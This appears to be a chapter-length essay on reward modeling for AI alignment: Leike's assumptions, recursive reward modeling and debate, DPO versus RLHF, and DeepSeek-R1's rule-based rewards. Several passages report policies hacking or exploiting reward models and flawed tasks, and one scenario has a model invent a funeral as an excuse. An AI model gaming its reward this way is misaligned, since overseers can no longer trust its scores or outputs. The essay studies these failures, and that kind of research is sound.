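By 2022 the first assumption looked easier to satisfy in one respect. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, recalled that researchers had once expected advanced AI to come from agents trained from scratch in games. Such agents would know how to win and survive but very little about people, so developers would have to teach them what humans care about. Language models, by contrast, "come preloaded" with detailed knowledge of human preferences and values because they learn from human writing. The 2018 paper had raised a similar possibility, that an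 agent competent at broad real-world tasks might already have concepts such as fairness and cooperation, and that a user could then explain a goal in those terms with much less feedback.

Leike's main evidence was InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the standard name for training a policy against a reward model learned from human judgments. About 50,000 comparisons improved its human preference scores as much as making the model over 100 times larger would have, and Leike would have been amazed by a factor of just five.

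However, a model that has learned what people value may still give unreliable scores when an agent trains against it. Leike drew this distinction too. He said that learning human values shouldn't differ fundamentally from learning to recognize a cat, but that it was unclear how well optimizing for such fuzzy goals would work. A language model might correctly explain, if asked, why inventing a funeral is wrong. A reward model built from it can still score a draft that invents one highly, because none of its training comparisons taught it to use that knowledge in scoring.

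Optimization also makes rare errors matter more. Suppose that a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 drafts correctly and gives the remaining one far too high a score. Someone who uses it to pick the best of 10 drafts has about a 1% chance of picking an overrated one. With 1,000 drafts the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%, although the model's accuracy is the same. This problem rarely arises in cat recognition, because hardly anyone searches through thousands of pictures for the one that a classifier most confidently mistakes for a cat, but training an agent against a reward model is this kind of search.

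### What "easier" means

Leike and colleagues suggested that "easier" in the second assumption could mean less effort, fewer insights, or lower computational complexity in the formal sense. A task can be easy in one of these senses and hard in another. Checking the arithmetic in a long tax return takes hours but no insight. A solver may be stuck on a crossword clue all morning, although the answer is obvious once somebody reveals it.

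Insight lets a user train an agent to do something the user can't do, but whether this is practical depends on the labor involved. If a novelist needs 1,000 hours to write a novel and a reader needs 10 hours to read one, a reader who compares 300 pairs of novels to train a reward model will spend 6,000 hours on it, enough time for the novelist to write six books. Because training requires many judgments, it can take more work than doing the task, even when each judgment takes much less.

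The 2018 paper exempts tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, from its assumption that evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior. If a user asks whether a lease allows the landlord to raise the rent, an agent can guess "no", and the user has to read the lease to check. Leike and colleagues argued that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. The agent can support a "yes" by quoting the clause, but a "no" is harder to support because the agent would have to show that no clause in the lease allows the increase.

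### Round trips and the P versus NP question

The paper's most precise argument uses the formal sense of "easier". One example is the problem of finding a round trip on a road map that visits every town exactly once. With 20 towns, there are $19! \approx 1.2 \times 10^{17}$ possible orders from a fixed start. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the time needed by every known method can grow exponentially with the number of towns. Checking a proposed trip is quick, because it takes only 20 look-ups to confirm that the roads exist and one pass through the list to confirm that no town appears twice.

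This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof, such as the round trip itself, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems, including the Hamiltonian cycle problem, are quick to check but slow to solve. In reward modeling, the agent proposes a behavior $x$ and the user applies a test $\varphi(x)$, so the agent's job resembles finding an $x$ that makes $\varphi(x)$ true. Leike and colleagues, who credit the analogy to Geoffrey Irving and coauthors, took the common belief that P and NP differ as support for the second assumption.

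Complexity theory offers fairly weak support when a person does the checking. The theory concerns the worst case, so if P and NP differ, no fast method solves every map, but many individual maps may still be easy. It also requires an exact, error-free test, and a reader's opinion of a novel is not one. Polynomial time can also be very long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI system may become impractically long when rewritten in steps a human can judge, even if the growth is polynomial. If 1,000 machine steps became $1{,}000^3$ human ones, a judge who checked one step per second would need about 32 years.

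### Helping the user to judge

Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modeling* to address the problem of the 6,000 hours. A user first trains a simple agent by ordinary reward modeling, then uses it to help judge the work of a more capable one, which may help judge the next. For the fantasy novel, assistants would summarize the plot, check the spelling, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The user would read their reports and give feedback on the novel without reading all of it. The user can train these assistants by ordinary reward modeling because each one's job is simpler than writing a novel and most educated people could do it.

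The procedure depends on the second assumption at every level, because each helper's task has to be easier than the task it helps to judge. Otherwise the user could train a new agent only with the help of one that was already as capable. The helpers also have to cover every part of the evaluation. If nobody checks whether the ending makes sense, the novelist agent may write whatever ending raises its other scores. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for omissions.

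*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether mistakes accumulate from one level to the next. If each of ten levels had an independent 5% chance of introducing a serious, uncorrected error, the chance of avoiding such errors altogether would be about 60%. The hope was that training could instead dampen small mistakes, for instance through agents that actively look for them. If errors were kept under control, one could argue by induction, from each agent to the next, that the whole series is aligned.

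In the LessWrong discussion, after a reader had taken recursive reward modeling to mean splitting the task itself into pieces, Leike gave a simpler example. One agent proposes a plan $x$. Another names the plan's largest weakness, $y$. The user decides whether $y$ really is a weakness and how serious it is, and judges the plan accordingly. If the plan is a school trip to a museum on Monday and the critic replies that the museum closes on Mondays, the user only has to look up the opening hours. Let $\varphi(x, y)$ be true when the plan passes despite the criticism. The planner then wants to make this true:

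$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

In words, there is a plan that survives every possible criticism. More levels of assistance add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". Such formulas can express nearly everything mathematicians care about, and Leike and colleagues took this as a sign that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. Paul Christiano commented that the analogy is loose because training doesn't really produce the best possible answer at each step. In the example, a plan that survives one critic has survived only the criticisms that this critic found and reported.

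### Is checking generally easier than making?

In 2022, then at OpenAI, Leike defended the second assumption as a very general principle, with evidence from ordinary life as well as computer science. A sport is worth watching only if most of the audience can tell who is ahead and who is playing well, while hardly any of them could play at that level. It is much easier to compare smartphones than to build a better one. Companies evaluate their employees in a fraction of the time the work takes, and if those evaluations were worthless, promotions and firings would be random and companies that dispensed with them should do better. (Leike also cited academic peer review.)

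Most of these activities have survived because people can judge them. Spectator sports, for example, depend on audiences being able to follow them. The 2016 Go match also shows that judging a result can be much easier than judging the behavior that led to it. Everybody could see who had won the second game, including people who couldn't see that move 37 was a good one. The match therefore supports the second assumption, which concerns outcomes, as long as the user can wait for the outcome.

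Leike gives nutritional supplements as an example of a product that buyers can't easily judge. They can't measure what is in the bottle without expensive laboratory equipment, and where regulation is light, low-quality products are often widespread. Some contain less of the active ingredient than the label claims. An agent trained on the approval of someone who can't check its work is in much the same position as the manufacturers, because it can win approval for poor work.

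In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth objected to the inference from P and NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the observation that checking is easier than solving within NP covers only problems where checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anybody can write one, such as a program that prints "hello", but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

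A commenter replied that the example had little to do with delegating work. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall may not be able to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but can always ask for a taller one. Likewise, a client who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. In the commenter's view, the intuition that checking is easier comes from everyday experience of delegation, and auditors do often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

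Wentworth answered that sending work back is a poor defense against somebody who is trying to get bad work accepted, since that person will look for flaws that the checker misses, and that auditors have an easy job only because nobody expects them to catch every fraud. The commenter agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but thought that this supported AI assistance. A security hole may be very hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once a helper has pointed it out. In the "underhanded C" contest, where programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly after somebody explained them. Leike makes the same argument in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, using the example of a language model that writes an entire code base while another points out possible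 bugs.

Two of the replies to this seem strong. Wentworth pointed out that people would see few hard-to-recognize flaws even if such flaws were common. Another participant observed that confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that there are none left. A user can fix every bug that the helper reports and still not know whether to run the program. For training a reward model, it may be enough to catch flaws often, because a flawed draft only has to lose its comparison with another draft. It probably isn't enough for deciding whether to hand over control of something dangerous, which requires more assurance.

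In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of the difference between his and Christiano's views of AI to Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy, which would make delegation workable in a deep and general sense.

### Signatures, encrypted dogs and large numbers

Leike conceded that some tasks are harder to evaluate than to do. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is yours. Similarly, encrypting a photograph of a dog is much easier than telling whether a file of apparently random data contains one. If the maker hands over the photograph and the key, however, anyone can check the file by repeating the encryption and comparing the results. The 2018 paper proposed the same fix for yes-or-no questions, but it isn't available for the signature, which has no such key.

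A subtler example comes from *Debate update*, in which Barnes and Christiano studied a method where two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They considered RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it is not prime but don't reveal its factors, which are vastly harder to find. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks a number $X$, and argues in two steps that it has no prime factor below $X$ and none above. The honest debater knows that at least one step is false but can't say which without finding a factor. Each debater ends up claiming that the other's argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

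Barnes and Christiano did not expect this case to cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain that the proof behind the fast test is much easier to check than the factors are to find. Leike replied similarly, then described a harder version, in which a model can reliably guess that a number is prime but can't offer evidence. An assistant can point out that the evidence is missing, and the user can discard the work. That is safe, but the user also loses answers that were right. The same applies to a new drug from a model that predicts its effects very accurately but can't explain them. Human trials wouldn't reveal side effects that take decades to appear.

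Leike was also unsure whether code is easier to evaluate than to write when nobody is allowed to run it. Most programmers evaluate a program partly by trying it out. If the program might contain something malicious, they have to read it first, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding one well-hidden flaw.

### Which tasks are easy to check

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and anybody can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, though it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

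Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. It depends on five conditions:

- Everybody agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond accepting or rejecting them.

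Some work can be made easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good tests save a programmer from reading every line of someone else's code. However, Wei is too optimistic in writing that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but not whether the site protects its users' passwords.

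Training a reward model is similar preparation for tasks that have no answer key. The model's scores are quick, easy to produce in bulk and continuous, which meets the needs for speed, scale and ranking. Agreement is less of an issue in the 2018 setting, because only one user's opinion counts. The scores track real quality only if both assumptions hold, meaning that the user can recognize good work and the model can learn what the user recognizes.

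Tasks without clear criteria of success remain difficult. Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though the team's research on supervising AI had focused on them for much of 2025. Leike's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels didn't benefit from reasoning, so the team's techniques added little. Leike also noted that people could still read and understand what current models produced, and that many current methods would no longer work in the same way once people couldn't.

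## Direct preference optimization and the case against a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that a language model can learn directly from a user's comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same data and the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward modeling. If it works as well, developers don't need the reward model, the central component of the 2018 design.

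### From the reward to the policy and back

Developers who train a language model by RLHF usually start from a *reference model*, which has learned to imitate good answers, and penalize the policy for drifting away from it. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers that the reward model can score accurately. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

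$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer.

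Suppose there are only two ways to decline the wedding invitation and $\beta = 1$. The reference model writes the curt draft A 60% of the time and the polite draft B 40% of the time, and their rewards are 0 and 2. The products are $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ and $0.4 \times e^2 \approx 2.96$, so $Z$ is about 3.56. The best policy therefore writes A 16.9% of the time and B 83.1%.

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction, to recover the reward from the policy:

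$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, $\log(0.831/0.4)$ is 0.73 and $\log(0.169/0.6)$ is −1.27. Adding $\log Z$, which is 1.27, gives back the rewards of 2 and 0. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and since both drafts answer the same prompt, the unknown $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}\right)$$

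A language model can compute everything on the right-hand side. Training uses the same penalty as before, $-\log P$ for each choice, but adjusts the policy itself. At the start the policy is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are 0, the predicted chance that the user picks B is 50%, and the penalty is 0.69. If the user picks B and training makes the two drafts equally likely, the difference becomes $0.22 + 0.18 = 0.40$, the prediction rises to 60%, and the penalty falls to 0.51. When the policy writes B 83.1% of the time, the prediction is 88% and the penalty is 0.13.

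### What DPO saves and what it gives up

DPO needs a fixed dataset of comparisons and two copies of a language model, one of them frozen. It avoids training a second network, generating answers throughout training, and tuning a reinforcement learning algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm for RLHF, on summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them about 57% of the time. The largest models in the study had 6 billion parameters.

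The subtitle of their paper calls a language model "secretly a reward model", because the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ acts as an implicit reward. But a developer can't inspect this reward separately from the policy. If the policy writes an excuse, such as an invented funeral, much more often than the reference model does, that excuse has a high implicit reward by definition, whatever the cause.

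The developer could still use the implicit reward to score a different agent's answers, but it tends to be less reliable for this than an ordinary reward model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that explicit preference models classify newly generated answers more accurately than implicit ones.

DPO in its original form also never scores an answer that the policy has just written. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, showed how this can go wrong. To adapt their example to the emails, suppose that the reference model writes A 50% of the time, B 40%, and C, the draft with the invented funeral, 10%. The user has compared only A and B, and chose B. A policy that writes A 5% of the time, B 20% and C 75% predicts that choice with 83% confidence, up from 50%. It has improved by DPO's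 measure, although B is now half as likely and most of the probability has moved to a draft that nobody judged. In RLHF the agent would produce C during training, and both the reward model and the penalty for drifting would apply to it. The reward model might overrate C too, but the penalty would limit how far the policy shifted toward it.

### Old answers and fresh ones

Training is *offline* when it uses a fixed set of comparisons and *online* when it uses answers the current policy has just produced. RLHF is online, and DPO can be too if something, usually a reward model, ranks the new answers.

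Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies in 42% of dialogues and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. In one safety experiment, 99.5% of the PPO model's answers were safe, against 55.4% for DPO. Repeated rounds of DPO on new answers, labeled by a learned reward model, raised DPO's figure to 99.9%, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's. On competition programming problems, the PPO model solved 22.4% and the DPO model solved none, while the model they were both trained from solved 15.2%. The programming reward came from running test cases, so that result favors reinforcement learning but is not evidence for or against learned reward models.

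Their experiments also give a reason to doubt early results favoring DPO, because a comparison with poorly tuned PPO can make DPO look better than it is. Training with a basic version of PPO reduced the share of introductory programming problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%, while training with larger batches and two other adjustments raised it to 44.4%.

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the difference in algorithms in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used the same DPO-like training rule online and offline, and compared policies that had drifted equally far from the reference model. They used a large preference model in place of human judgment. Online training did better on all four datasets. They then saved every answer and label from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. On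 three datasets this closed little of the gap, even though the policy saw the same examples in a different order. Filling the offline dataset with answers from a strong, fully trained policy didn't fix the problem either. In the offline runs, even the preferred answers became less likely during training, as B does in the example above.

More recent work suggests that reinforcement learning is not the essential ingredient. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of DPO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A reward model scored answers to ordinary user requests, and a program checked answers to mathematics problems.

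| Training | Win rate on user requests (AlpacaEval) | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, answering model updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Online DPO did at least as well as GRPO, and it was good enough for the answers to come from a model a few steps out of date. Only offline DPO did much worse. Its training pairs also came from a reward model's rankings or the checking program's verdicts, so the experiment measures the value of fresh answers rather than the effect of having no reward model. But fresh answers have to be judged, and a person can't judge thousands of them every hour, so online DPO usually keeps the reward model from the 2018 design even though it drops the reinforcement learning algorithm.

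The size of online reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO depends on the task. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, where online reinforcement learning reached 58.0% and DPO 49.1%. On harder competition problems, five training methods finished within 0.54 percentage points of one another. Li also tested 20 versions of DPO and found none significantly better than the original, so changing the formula is unlikely to make up for stale data.

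Online training can do worse than offline training. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO improved by about 0.6 on the study's measure and held that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of its starting score. The study attributes this to the online policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline training used the reward model only once, to label a fixed dataset. One remedy is to keep correcting the reward model, much as Leike and colleagues advised in 2018. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this approach beat both ordinary PPO and DPO on summarization and chat.

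### Why the detour should gain nothing

Online training usually outperforms DPO, which is odd because the reward model typically learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that by the data processing inequality, passing data through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any. The new answers generated during online training don't add any either, since no person judges them. The reward model only predicts what a person would say, based on those same comparisons.

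Swamy and colleagues also proved that under ideal conditions the two methods end in the same place. Suppose that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, which is plausible when both are versions of one neural network, and that training always finds the best fit. The two-stage method finds the scores that make people's choices most probable and converts them into a policy. DPO searches through the same scores, already written as policies. Rewriting the candidates doesn't change which of them fits best, so both methods choose the same one. (With a reference model, the proof also assumes that the network can represent the best policy.)

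To see where this fails in practice, the researchers trained Pythia language models to summarize Reddit posts, using offline and online DPO. Both versions started from the same model and used the same human comparisons and DPO training rule. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new training pair. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the online results. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points even when the researchers used only a fraction of the comparisons. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, with no new human judgments.

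They tested several explanations:

- If fresh samples simply made the optimization easier, more of them should help. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result.
- If offline training failed because it didn't hold the policy close enough to the reference model, the gap should have disappeared here, because both arms used the same penalty.
- If reward models benefited from more varied data, a narrow dataset should have removed their advantage. Online training still helped when every summary in the data came from one model.
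- If reward models were only better on unfamiliar answers, they should have had no edge on familiar ones. They were more accurate on those too, which left the question of why.

### When judging is easier to learn

The surviving explanation is that a simple reward model is easier to learn than a good policy. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A reward model can learn what counts as success from a few comparisons in which a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is preferred to one that doesn't. A policy has to produce the right turn in every square, which takes far more examples to learn.

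Writing has the same structure. To judge a finished email, a reward model might only need to check that it thanks the hosts and tells the truth. A policy choosing the next word has to take into account everything that could follow. With $\beta = 1$ and no reference model, the value of adding word $a$ to the text so far, $s$, is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} e^{r(y)}$$

The sum covers every possible way to finish the email. DPO learns these values directly from the comparisons. The two-stage method learns $r$, which may be much simpler, and leaves the rest to online training, which can generate as many new samples as the budget allows. On this account, the reward model narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, whereas DPO searches all policies.

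This would explain why a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one of equal size. It also implies that online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing, which Swamy and colleagues tested in two ways. They first cut the summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan, and online training then added at most about one percentage point. They next returned to longer summaries but replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A judge would have to know that human summary for each post, and a policy that knew it could just copy it. Online training added nothing here, but another pass of offline training brought a small gain, so the scores had not reached their maximum.

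These are good tests, because the hypothesis could easily have failed them, but there are only a few and they all involve summarization. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for improvement of any kind. The hypothesis doesn't obviously account for Tang and colleagues' shuffled data, since the preference model had labeled those examples and offline training on them still lagged.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the related argument that implicit reward models rank answers less accurately because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained a small language model on the round-trip problem that Leike and colleagues had used to support the second assumption. Its implicit reward distinguished valid trips from invalid ones on new maps with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than an explicit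 reward model, yet the same model never produced a valid trip. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, so a policy can make every valid trip seven times as likely and still almost never write one.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit reward models' dependence on exact wording. Raising the probability of "thank you for inviting us" can lower the probability of "we're grateful you asked", because the two are alternatives for the same place in the sentence. An explicit reward model uses the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which is similar for paraphrases. In one experiment, explicit models ranked paraphrased answers perfectly, while implicit models were right about 2% of the time. On different subjects, such as code after training on chat, the implicit models did as well or better. Their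 findings weaken the part of Swamy and colleagues' case that rests on ranking accuracy, but not the part that rests on the two-word and ROUGE-L results.

Theory supports a limited version of the hypothesis. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) considers a reward that depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of an answer. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, while a suitable reward model can achieve roughly $k \log d / n$. If 5 features out of 1,000 matter, those numerators are 1,000 and about 35. But when the reward model is too limited to represent what people want and the policy network is not, DPO does at least as well as RLHF given unlimited data.

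If Swamy and colleagues are right, the case for a separate reward model depends on a version of the second assumption. Leike and colleagues assumed that judging is easier than doing for the user, whereas the hypothesis requires judging to be easier for a neural network, meaning it takes fewer examples to learn. The first can be true without the second, since a reader may know at once which of two poems is better while a network needs a great many comparisons to predict the choice. On tasks where judging is no easier to learn than doing, a developer could use DPO and lose little except the ability to inspect and reuse the reward.

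### Current practice

Xu and colleagues observed in 2024 that DPO often led academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude were trained with reward models and PPO. A year later, Swamy and colleagues found that almost all of the most capable models still used a reward model followed by online training. DPO remains popular where simplicity matters, and many developers now run it in rounds, using a reward model to rank new answers between rounds.

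*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, keeps the separate reward model for work that no program can check. Its last stage trains the model to give concise, helpful and harmless answers. This stage takes prompts from a public preference dataset, ignores the human choices recorded there, and uses an existing open reward model to score the policy's new answers. One recipe is weak evidence of what the largest companies do, but it is an example of the reuse that Leike and colleagues hoped for. On a more varied set of prompts, however, the reward model had trouble scoring the answers reliably, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions.

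## DeepSeek-R1 and the move to automatic checks and written criteria

A developer may not need a learned reward for work that a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this with R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published an account in *Nature* later that year. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the model's reasoning with fixed rules instead of a reward model, as they explain in *DeepSeek-R1*. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential".

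### Answer keys and test cases

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, directly from a model that had only learned to continue text. The reward had two equally weighted parts, neither of which measured the quality of the model's reasoning. For the accuracy part, a program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, or ran the model's code on test cases. The format part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between designated markers.

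For each question the policy wrote 16 answers, and GRPO, the algorithm that compares answers within a group, gave each one an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose that all 16 answers have the right format and 4 are correct. Counting only the accuracy reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

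Over 10,400 training steps, the rules graded about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. As the model began to recheck its own work, its answers grew longer and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had skipped human demonstrations at this stage in case they limited what the model would try. Leike and colleagues had made a similar argument against imitation in 2018.

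Guo and colleagues write that they avoided neural reward models in this training because they had seen policies hack such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. They add that retraining the reward model, which is the remedy the 2018 paper recommended, would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

Rules also let the policy change more, because an answer key works just as well on answers unlike any earlier ones. DeepSeek kept a small penalty for drifting from the reference model but replaced that model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from its starting point.

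The rules limited what DeepSeek could train on. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not reliably check them, and it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. A rule can also be wrong, as a later section on software tests describes. In the comparison mentioned earlier, R1-Zero exploited flawed tasks far more often than DeepSeek-V3.

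### Learned rewards in the last 400 steps

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. To produce R1, DeepSeek returned to the same base model and first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then alternated reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 selected examples. One new reward measured the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. In an experiment on a smaller model, this reward slightly reduced programming performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.

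The final stage of reinforcement learning added two learned reward models. One scored the helpfulness of the final answer alone, to interfere less with the reasoning. The other scored the safety of everything the model wrote. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference comparisons made by its own earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers across the dataset so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favor long ones.

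DeepSeek used these preference rewards for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. With longer training, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek therefore dealt with reward hacking by stopping early. Guo and colleagues say that reinforcement learning at scale remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, where they could not build a reliable reward.

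| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, with 79.8% against 79.2% on AIME, and trailed it on the science questions. The final stage brought large gains on open-ended requests, but the scores in the last two rows of the table are less reliable evidence than votes from people. GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's judging prompt to collect V3's comparisons, so R1 was in effect trained for a judge with the same instructions. On Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them.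 A week after its release, R1 shared first place in the site's style-adjusted ranking.

### What R1 keeps of the 2018 design

R1's reasoning training keeps the source of the reward separate from the policy. A developer can inspect the answer key, correct it, and reuse it with another model. Reuse works better here than it did with the frozen Atari reward model, because a correct answer key stays accurate for a stronger agent.

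R1 drops the step of learning the reward from a user. Human intentions still shape the reward, but they enter before training starts, when a person writes a question with a known answer or a test for a program. For these problems, a correct answer is nearly all that anybody wants, as a win is in Go. R1's success in mathematics is therefore little evidence for or against the first assumption, that a model can learn a user's intentions, but it is good evidence for the second assumption on tasks where a program evaluates the result.

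The developers of Mellum 2, a smaller language model, applied the same approach to all their reinforcement learning data. Every prompt had an unambiguous automatic check, so, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), they did not have to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". This choice suits their data, but it leaves out tasks for which nobody can write such a check.

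### Judges that reason before they score

The reward models described so far are *scalar*: they read an answer and output a number. A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes out an assessment first and then gives a score or picks a winner. It can work through a calculation or compare an answer with the instructions point by point, and a developer can read what it wrote. (The written reasons may not be what actually determined the verdict.)

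Some of these judges also look things up. The scalar reward model in the earlier example scored the email with the invented funeral as it would any warm email that gave a reason. A judge with access to the user's calendar could find that the user was going abroad that weekend and had no funeral to attend.

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of this kind for long factual answers. They had a language model answer each question twice, once with a relevant document and once without, and treated the answer written with the document as the better one. This gave them 27,000 labeled pairs without any human comparisons. The judge searched for evidence, chose an answer, and earned a reward if the choice was correct, plus a bonus if it had also used suitable tools. Because each choice could be checked against a label, DeepSeek's method could be used to train the judge.

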